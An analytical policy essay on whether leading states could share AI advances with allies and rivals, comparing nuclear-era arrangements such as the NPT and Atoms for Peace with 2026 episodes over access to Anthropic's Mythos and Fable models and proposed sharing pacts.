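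American officials also misjudged their lead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too backward for that. The Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American planners. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader has little reason to share with a follower it believes is far behind.

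Meanwhile, in August 1945, the United States had published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it built the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to define what scientists could discuss in public, and thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation, and Soviet scientists found it helpful.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that international control would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military power on both sides or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. They also conclude, more hopefully, that a frightening enough new technology can lead a government to adopt a proposal that would normally look naive. But the shock in 1945 was the destruction of two cities at the end of a world war, and they caution that a future technology may not give such a visible warning.

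Another study of the Baruch Plan, which Hatz summarises, concludes that a rival will not accept a proposal that locks in the other side's lead. This is a problem for any pact in which the leader shares older AI advances but stays ahead.

### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so American secrecy protected less. That December, Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" in a speech to the United Nations. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but the United States and other suppliers mostly sent reactors and fuel directly to the countries that wanted them. A recipient typically promised to use what it received peacefully, but it did not have to give up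 nuclear weapons altogether.

Soviet diplomats warned in 1954 that power reactors would also produce material for bombs. The two superpowers later shared this worry, and by the end of 1966 they had agreed on the core of a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to countries without them.

The superpowers' draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contained nothing about sharing technology. Countries without the bomb objected that it would divide the world permanently into two classes and give them nothing for accepting the lower one. Some of these countries had bargaining power, since American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in the second half of 1967, and the United Nations General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968.

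Article III of the treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, but says the checks must not hamper their economic development or peaceful nuclear work. Under Article IV, all members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes. Article VI commits them to pursue disarmament negotiations.

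The promise in Article IV of the NPT is broad but vague. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* records that negotiators rejected several governments' proposals to oblige the technology's owners to hand over specific information and materials. The treaty therefore doesn't entitle any country to a particular reactor or design.

### Was the treaty a real bargain?

Stafford and Trager treat the treaty as a working example of their model. The superpowers were willing to offer civilian technology because several countries were close to building a bomb. Most countries without the bomb were willing to join because they were not too close to building one and valued help with nuclear energy. On their reading, the gap in nuclear technology was in the middle range where a sharing pact can hold.

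The political scientist Dane Swango rejects this account. He argues that Article IV was hardly a concession, because the United States was already exporting civilian nuclear technology and continued to choose recipients according to its broader interests. It was also willing to supply some countries that stayed outside the treaty. *ISSF Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) discusses Swango's work alongside other new research on the treaty's origins. Eliza Gheorghe finds his argument compelling but would have liked to see how Soviet thinking about Article IV changed. Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took its duties under Articles IV and VI very seriously.

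The two sides are partly answering different questions. Swango explains why the United States signed, while Stafford and Trager mostly explain why other countries did. An offer can matter to the country that receives it even if the leader gives up little by making it, and Swango accepts that the other countries demanded something in exchange. Other countries may even find a promise easier to believe when it suits the leader's own interests.

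But Swango's evidence about countries outside the treaty is harder for Stafford and Trager to answer. If a country could get American reactors without joining the treaty, the reactors gave it little reason to join. In the early years, Article IV may therefore have done more to make an unequal treaty acceptable than to reward restraint.

Countries also had other reasons not to build nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say how much the civilian technology achieved by itself. The United States protected West Germany and Japan with its own nuclear weapons and could threaten to withdraw that protection from an ally that built a bomb. In the mid-1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium. It cancelled the purchase after the United States pressured it, using both the alliance and South Korea's civilian nuclear programme as leverage.

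The overall record looks good. American intelligence once warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons, and the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) lists only five that acquired them after the original nuclear powers: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Israel probably had its first weapon before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. South Africa later dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty. Only North Korea joined the treaty and later tested a bomb, although Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members.

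The superpowers cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb, but kept building their own. The countries that gave up the option of building one included American allies, Soviet allies and states aligned with neither. A similar arrangement for AI might persuade middle powers to stay out of dangerous work, but the treaty offers little evidence that one would slow a race between the United States and China.

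### India's test and the conditions that followed

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. Its engineers then built their own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, using a chemical process that the United States had made public. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing that plutonium and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had made no general promise not to build nuclear weapons.

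The main suppliers responded by coordinating their export rules in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Henry Kissinger worked to bring in France, which had not joined the treaty. The historian William Burr, whose research Gheorghe discusses in the Gavin and colleagues roundtable, shows that this meant settling for rules every supplier could accept.

Gibbons (2020) finds in *Supply to Deny* that after India's test, most major suppliers also began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. From then on, the exchange worked more like the bargain Stafford and Trager describe, because states that stayed out could lose access to the technology.

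The threat of losing access was weaker when another supplier was willing to step in. The United States had been selling fuel for India's power station at Tarapur. A 1978 American law required countries buying American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, and France took over the fuel supply in the early 1980s. West Germany resisted American pressure to cancel a large nuclear deal it had signed in 1975 with Brazil, which, like India, was then outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

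### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

Several statistical studies suggest that nuclear assistance makes weapons more likely. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. About 80% of the countries that began weapons programmes had received civilian help first. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available.

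Many other countries received civilian nuclear help and never tried to build a bomb, so the 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Weapons programmes are also rare. If 20 countries started one over roughly 6,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), the average chance was about 0.3% a year. Even if assistance multiplied that chance by five, it would stay below 2% a year.

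Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looks at more dangerous help, which he calls sensitive assistance: weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, and plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. States that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. France, for example, helped Israel build a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own aid programme in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). The programme also supports medicine and farming, but they found the link between aid and weapons in projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. This suggests that the link depends on the type of aid.

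All these studies face selection bias. A government that already wants a bomb has more reason to ask for reactors and training, so aid and weapons may be correlated even if the aid has no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 countries secretly want a bomb. Fifteen of those 20 receive aid, and so do 20 of the other 80. Of the countries that want a bomb, 40% start a weapons programme whether or not they receive aid, and none of the others do.

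| | Countries that received help | Countries that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 35 | 65 |
| Programmes if help has no effect | 6 (17%) | 2 (3%) |
| Programmes if help halves the risk | 3 (9%) | 2 (3%) |

In this invented example, help seems to make a weapons programme more than five times as likely, even though it has no effect. Even if help halved the risk, countries that received it would still be almost three times as likely as others to have a programme. Researchers can adjust for measurable factors such as wealth and military threats, but a government's secret intentions are much harder to measure.

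Selection can also make assistance look safer than it is, because suppliers may turn away the countries they trust least. It can make the treaty look more effective than it is, too. Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann's study also found treaty members less likely to start a weapons programme, but countries with no interest in a bomb had the least to lose by joining.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds, more reassuringly, that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such a programme gives a country skills useful for building weapons, but it also attracts foreign attention and makes sanctions more painful.

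These findings can all be true, because civilian help can make a bomb easier to build while the fear of losing that help makes building one less attractive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the supplier shares and whether it can later cut off the benefit. A supplier can withhold the fuel that a power station needs every year or two, but a plant for extracting plutonium keeps working after relations break down.

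### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with coded locks, called permissive action links, in the early 1960s. It started with those in Europe, where it feared that a rogue officer or an ally might seize one. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar devices.

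American officials explained what the locks did and why they were useful, but withheld the designs, which could have helped someone bypass a lock and might have revealed how the weapon around it worked. They set a similar limit when they discussed safety with France in the 1970s.

Jeffrey Ding uses this case and later ones in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) to explain when rivals can share safety technology. According to Hatz's summary, this depends largely on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A rival's engineers can often develop a simple device on their own once they know the principle. More complex technology requires engineers from both countries to work together closely, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information.

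In the 1990s, American and Russian laboratories worked together on a large scale to secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. A smaller exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended late in the decade amid accusations that China had stolen American designs. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing in 2016, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official cooperation. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026.

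The recipient must also trust the supplier. After 2001 the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear weapons but did not share the locks used on American weapons. Pakistani officials were wary of American devices anyway, because they feared a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. A government that received safety software for its AI systems would have similar reasons to look for a backdoor.

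It is hard to tell how much McNaughton's openness improved safety. The Soviet Union did develop its own locks, but its leaders had always kept tight control over their weapons and might have adopted locks anyway. Sharing the principle was still a sensible risk for the United States, since it revealed little and safer Soviet weapons also protected Americans. Sharing it did not limit how many weapons either country built.

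### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to develop defences that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. He soon suggested that the United States might share the results with the Soviet Union, and repeated the offer to Mikhail Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985.

In a July 1986 letter to Gorbachev, Reagan offered to negotiate about sharing the benefits of missile defences. For five years both countries would limit themselves to research, development and testing. A country that then wanted to deploy defences would have to propose a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If the two could not agree within two years, either could deploy its defences alone after six months' notice.

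The Soviet Union feared a missile shield that was far from perfect because such a shield is most useful to the side that strikes first. Suppose each country has 10,000 warheads and the United States has a shield that stops 90% of incoming ones. If the Soviet Union attacks first with everything it has, 1,000 warheads get through. If the United States attacks first and destroys 90% of the Soviet warheads on the ground, only 1,000 are left to fire back, and the shield stops all but 100.

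Sharing could have removed much of this danger. A Soviet shield as good as the American one would have stopped most of an American first strike, leaving far more Soviet warheads to retaliate. But both shields had to arrive at the same time, and that was when the United States would have had the most to gain by delaying the transfer.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take his offer to share missile defence seriously when the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. American export controls already restricted such ordinary technology, and missile defence would be far more sensitive. Reagan appears to have been sincere, but he would leave office in January 1989, years before the system could be ready, and could not bind a later president or Congress. American officials also had a strong reason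 to resist sharing the details, because doing so would have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat the system.

The 1986 Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on missile defences to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. The two men signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to missile defence. Each side could count the missiles the other destroyed, but the defences Reagan had promised to share did not yet exist.

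A government that promised to share transformative AI after building it would be making a similar offer. It could make the promise easier to believe by sharing some useful technology now. In 2026 the United States was still keeping its most advanced AI chips from China, which gave Chinese leaders a reason like Gorbachev's to doubt such a promise.

### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium, and few countries can make either. A country that steals a weapon design still has to produce this material. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is. Most nuclear power stations use fuel in which 3% to 5% of the uranium is the type that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 90% in a typical uranium bomb.

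AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear fuel, since they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. But Hatz cites research that finds limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and the release of a model's weights has no exact parallel in nuclear history. Chips also last for years, whereas a reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier that ships chips instead of renting them out gives up leverage that a fuel supplier keeps.

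AI models are easy to copy, which makes leaks harder to contain. A country that receives a reactor has only that one reactor, and the IAEA can check that no fuel has gone missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no missing material to detect. Whoever holds the copy can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. A leader that shares weights and relies on the built-in safeguards would be making a mistake similar to that of Oppenheimer's group, which hoped to supply nuclear fuel that nobody could turn into a weapon.

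The Non-Proliferation Treaty also depends on a distinction between civilian and military uses. It can promise reactors and forbid bombs because they are different machines. Even so, the technologies overlap, since enriching uranium to 5% for reactor fuel takes about 70% of the work needed to reach 90% for weapons. With AI, the same model may help a hospital write software and an army find weaknesses in an enemy's network. A leader in AI would struggle to share the first ability and withhold the second, so sharing AI for civilian use could give away much of the military capability the bargain was supposed to restrict.

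Zaidi and Dafoe also note that extra nuclear warheads add little to a country's security once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Nuclear powers could therefore eventually live with rough equality. An AI leader might always see a military or economic reason to stay ahead, and private companies would keep advancing the technology even if governments wanted to stop.

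A country that leads in AI has more to trade than a nuclear supplier does. Only about 30 countries operate nuclear power stations, whereas almost every country could use a better AI model across its economy. Threatening to cut off AI access could therefore be more effective than threatening to cut off reactor fuel, provided that no other supplier steps in, as France did for India's Tarapur plant. Chinese companies already publish capable models that anyone can download, so an American offer of access will persuade a country to show restraint only if it is much better than what that country can get without promising anything.

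## Who has been given access to US frontier AI in 2026?

In 2026 organisations in allied countries used some of the most capable American models, lost access overnight after a government order, and regained the publicly available one within three weeks. These unplanned events are the closest thing so far to a real test of sharing AI among allies. The United States kept control of access throughout. Its main aim was to protect computer networks and supply chains, and it did not ask its allies to slow their own AI work in return for access.

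### Mythos for cyber defence

Anthropic designed its Mythos models to find flaws in computer code. This can help organisations such as hospitals repair their systems, but it can also help attackers break in, so Anthropic kept Mythos off general sale and offered it to selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. By early June, organisations in more than 15 countries, including healthcare, communications, power and water companies, had used Mythos to scan their systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

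*US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage, and that in one government test it found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. Britain was among the few countries that could evaluate the model at first. European Union institutions also wanted to study it and openly demanded access.

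Allies have a reason to want their own access because the model can be used for both defence and espionage. A defender who finds a flaw in widely used software wants everyone to repair it, but a spy agency can exploit the flaw only until it is repaired. An allied government that cannot run the model has to trust the Americans to pass on the flaws they find.

### The order of 12 June

The US government intervened just after Anthropic released its two newest models. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5, for approved cyber defenders, used the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*.

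On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Americans living abroad could have kept access. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check nationality in time, so it switched off both models for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. US export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but applying that rule to an online service with users worldwide was new. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they needed their own ways to check users' nationality.

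The government cited national security. It had a serious case, because anyone who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards might have gained hacking capabilities close to those of Mythos 5. Stopping access first and examining the risk afterwards is reasonable if the danger is large and officials do not yet understand it.

But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order cut off Japanese hospitals, yet it would not have affected an American criminal's account. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate, and describes it as a reversal of policy. Less than a year earlier, Trump had ordered a programme to promote exports of American AI. An expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region.

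### "Trusted partners" at Evian

Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian-les-Bains, France. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries talked with American officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced American models despite the restrictions. Diplomats described the talks to Reuters, and The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report.

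One of the diplomats said the partners could be countries or companies. If countries qualified, a government could vouch for its own banks and hospitals and bargain on their behalf, but Washington would judge each foreign firm itself if companies qualified, and the firm's government might have little say.

A White House official told reporters that the administration was in open communication with its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model. G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, but the promise did not itself give allies a model they could use to scan a power station.

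The following week, American officials hosted a summit of Pax Silica, an initiative they had launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and other supplies AI needs. On 25 June, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, as reported in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), but Fable 5 was still unavailable to all of them.

The European Union joined Pax Silica that week. The European Commission stressed that the initiative's declaration was a political statement and not legally binding. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats a Euronews report that France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Global Times has an interest in highlighting such disagreements, but France was worried about depending on American suppliers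 before the June order.

There is little evidence that Washington used the missing models to bring the EU into Pax Silica, though the timing might suggest it. The group had been gaining members for months, and the conditions Lutnick announced for restoring the models concerned only Anthropic.

### How access came back

American organisations got access first, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to "trusted" organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Nordqvist put their number at more than 100, including many of the country's largest companies, and noted that the administration had not explained in detail how it chose them. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 was still restricted at that point.

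The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | The general public | Selected organisations, including some in more than 15 countries |
| 12 to 25 June | No customers | No customers of Mythos 5 |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved American organisations |
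| From 1 July | The general public again | Approved American organisations, with foreign partners still under discussion |

Anthropic had to make promises to get the controls lifted. It agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, according to Lutnick's letter to the company, which ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes from a BBC report. It also introduced new safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards for assessing the security of AI models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the resulting arrangement a "fragile truce". The government had therefore used access as leverage, but over a US company.

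Foreign cyber defenders had to wait longer to regain Mythos 5 than the general public did to regain Fable 5. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still talking to the government about restoring Mythos 5 to its international partners, as reported in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It is unclear when those partners got it back. A foreign hospital that had relied on Mythos could use Fable 5 from 1 July, but Fable 5's safeguards might block some of the same work.

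The speed of the recovery is still encouraging for allies. After the McMahon Act stopped most sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain in 1946, Congress waited 12 years before allowing the exchange of weapon designs again. One likely reason AI access recovered faster is that AI models have paying customers. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to press for a quick settlement, whereas no American company lost its main product because of the McMahon Act. Allies would have no such advocate if they depended on a government laboratory's model.

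### European frustration before the NATO summit

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Drawing on a Politico report, Stanciuc wrote just before the meeting that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because the United States decides which allies can use the most advanced AI. Washington had gone back and forth between export controls and wider access for allies, which frustrated European governments. They wanted the American models and were also building their own defence AI. Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention the dispute.

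Helen Popp, Estonia's ambassador for cyber affairs, told Politico that allies can use every capability that their adversaries can, if they move first. That need to move first is why even a short interruption worried defenders. A flaw that a hospital would have found on 13 June may stay open until July, and an attacker with a different model can keep looking for it.

Washington's control also gives an ally that fears losing access more reason to find a substitute. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to an ally, and a weaker model that the ally runs itself is worth 70 after all costs. Losing the American model without warning would cost the ally 150 that year in emergency work and lost protection. If the ally thinks the chance of a shutdown is *p*, the American model is worth 100 − 150*p* on average, which is less than the value of its own model once *p* exceeds 20%.

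Before June, an ally that put the chance of being cut off at 5% would have expected a value of 92.5 from the American model and kept it. If the June order raised its estimate to 25%, the expected value would fall to 62.5 and the ally would prefer to run its own model. These figures are invented, and a real ally could pay for both. But each time the US cuts off access, fewer allies continue to depend on American models.

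An ally's choice of substitute also affects the AI race. An ally that runs a weaker open model, such as Kimi K3, may become dependent on Chinese developers, but it does not add a competitor at the frontier. An ally that starts its own frontier project would be a new competitor, and if several did so, Washington would have encouraged the kind of race among allies that a sharing pact is supposed to prevent.

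### British testers and the trusted partner list

Access for safety testing was just as easy to interrupt. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and the risk of misuse, sometimes before their release. By early October the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before releasing them. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the story, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment.

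The reason for the original request is unclear. Officials may have wanted fewer people to see an unreleased model, because it is a valuable secret and testers learn what it can do before anyone has prepared defences against it. They may also have disliked letting a foreign government's institute judge American products. Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although Reuters saw signs of a shift. Two days before the Telegraph's report, his new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

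The episode is a bad sign for pacts that plan to start with safety cooperation. Britain is one of the closest American allies, and letting its experts test a model gives away much less than sharing the model's weights. Outside testers can also slow a hurried developer by finding a problem before release. Yet the administration discouraged this testing by request, which requires no new law or formal notice, so it could easily do the same again.

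American companies faced uncertainty too. By September the White House had a trusted partner programme that let companies use the most advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in American business and reported widespread confusion about the programme outside the administration. An ally that wants to qualify needs to know the conditions, including any security standard it must meet, though a secret or unclear list may make it harder for an attacker to pick a target.

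### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, the United States made a more formal agreement with some of its partners by signing the San Francisco Declaration at a Pax Silica meeting. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early reports, including EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, listed nine governments, omitting Singapore. The State Department's announcement and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) list all ten.

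Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the text in detail. The signatories promised to work together to protect two kinds of assets:

- sensitive technologies, including goods, software, materials and know-how, that could give a hostile state a military, intelligence or economic advantage
- critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications systems

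They also agreed to enforce their own protective policies more strongly and to rely less on a few suppliers. The declaration states that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". The participants proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI use across the economy, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of AI itself.

The agreement deals mainly with leakage. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg pointed out that the know-how for a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. A weak point in one country can therefore expose the others. A pact to share AI advances would need this kind of cooperation on security. But the signatories did not promise to share any particular model, weights or training method. They recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging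 technologies", which leaves the leading country free to decide what is beneficial.

The declaration also leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). In March, the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. A separate project would use AI and encrypted records to check cargo passing through Panama. It might eventually help catch smuggled chips, but it cannot stop anyone from copying a model over the internet.

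Before the signing, EU countries had objected to vague definitions, the American insistence on the word "superintelligence", and risks to the EU's freedom to make its own rules (Euronews, *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). If "sensitive technology" has no clear limits, a signatory cannot know which exports its partners will later expect it to block. But the US has good reason to define the term broadly, because a fixed list would soon be out of date.

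Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to join the following week, according to the Ukrainian news site Internetua. It is unclear whether they all joined.

Bean supports the wider initiative but acknowledges in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it excludes Canada and Mexico. A loose agreement is easier to sign and expand, but it gives members little to rely on when their interests conflict with Washington's.

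The signatories did not name China, but few people doubted that they had it in mind. They signed four days before Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten governments of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Chinese leaders may have expected such an agreement, but the United States offered China nothing in it that might have made the allies' closer cooperation less alarming.

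### Where allies stood in early December

By early December, people in allied countries could again use the public American models. To use the strongest cyber models, they still needed a company's invitation and the US government's consent. British testers could examine new models before release if the developers agreed. Ten governments had promised to protect AI supply chains together, but this did not entitle any of them to use a model.

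The terms were much weaker than those of the 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain, which committed the two countries to exchanging information for ten years. The June order took effect the day it was issued. Allies also received nothing that would help them build a frontier model, so they had little to threaten in return when the US withdrew access.

These events are weak evidence about whether sharing can slow a race, because the US government did not ask its allies to hold back from dangerous AI work. They are better evidence of how a leader behaves when sharing conflicts with its own security. The US government cut off access before consulting its allies, and restored it to American organisations before allied ones. It may have had good reason to act quickly, since a dangerous model can do harm within days. But a follower would take a serious risk by giving up its own AI programme in exchange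 for access, unless it had a much firmer promise.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a second case, Anthropic and OpenAI used AI in 2026 to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, and told the US government what they had found. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

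In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. It is unclear whether the companies or the US government have told allied governments.

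Allies have a strong claim to know about attacks on cryptographic standards, because governments and banks around the world rely on many of the same ones. The US government also has a strong reason for caution. Even if it withdraws an ally's access to a model, the ally will still know how an attack works, and a leaked attack could expose American systems along with everyone else's.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). If she is right, a pause in the United States would give its rivals time to find the same weaknesses while defenders learned nothing new.

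Her argument also implies a limit on how long a leader can safely wait to tell allies about a weakness. If a rival will find the same weakness in 24 months and an ally needs 18 months to replace the affected systems, Washington has 6 months to tell the ally. If the rival needs only 12 months, the ally will be exposed for 6 months even if it learns of the problem today. Spies can also store encrypted messages now and read them once they have the attack, so each month of delay gives them more to read.

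Telling many governments at once is risky too, because any of them might leak the details. Washington could reduce this risk by telling its allies which systems to replace without describing the attack, much as American officials explained the purpose of coded locks to the Soviet Union but withheld the designs. But a spy who learned which systems the allies were replacing would still know where to look for the weakness.

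## How could a sharing pact be set up and run?

When the US government cut off foreign users' access to two American models in June 2026, no agreement gave allied governments a right to advance warning or a way to respond. A sharing pact would need to set rules for such cases before they arise. Researchers have published several designs for such pacts since 2024, some for allies only and others that include both the United States and China.

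### Designs for allies

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club built around the United States and its democratic allies but open to most states that accept its terms. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and keep advanced chips away from outsiders. The benefits would compensate members for the regulation, and the chip controls would stop outsiders from undercutting that regulation. Poorer members would help decide what they received, which might be cheap access to models, computing capacity to run them, training or cash.

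A central body would write safety standards, and each government would turn them into national law. Inspectors and other members would check the results. O'Keefe borrows this from the Financial Action Task Force, whose members assess one another's rules against money laundering. The pact would not cover models without dangerous abilities. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier chips and software.

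The main danger is that a state could join, collect chips and weights, and then leave with them. O'Keefe acknowledges this and says the benefits must be generous but also safe if the recipient defects, but doesn't explain how to achieve both. Access and rented computing come closest to meeting both conditions, because the leader can withdraw them. Hatz records another complaint, that clubs of advanced states divide the world into haves and have-nots, as critics say the nuclear treaties did.

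Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states whose safety rules an international agency had approved. Each chip would have an identity number in a register, which could start with reports from six companies. Auditors would check chips at random to detect smuggling. If they checked 60 of a state's chips, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing if the state had diverted 5% of them, and a 45% chance if it had diverted 1%. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that lost its supply would gradually fall behind.

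The same allies could then train frontier models together. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a data centre in the United States and train a pilot model. They would pay for a larger model only if the pilot went well. Allies would either use the model over the internet or let a licensed organisation in each country hold the weights. Belfield compares the project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's payments affected how much technology it received and how early it got the aircraft.

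Belfield responds to concerns about spying by arguing that American agencies would guard the data centre and that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with close allies. Staff would need intrusive vetting and might work in windowless rooms without their phones, which would make recruitment harder and research slower.

After June 2026, allies might worry more about having no vote. Belfield doubts that Washington would accept decisions by consensus, by majority or by votes weighted by funding, since the project could stall or the United States could be outvoted. Allies could complain or leave, but could not take the data centre with them. Belfield argues that the United States would still have to keep most of them satisfied because it needs their chip factories and machines.

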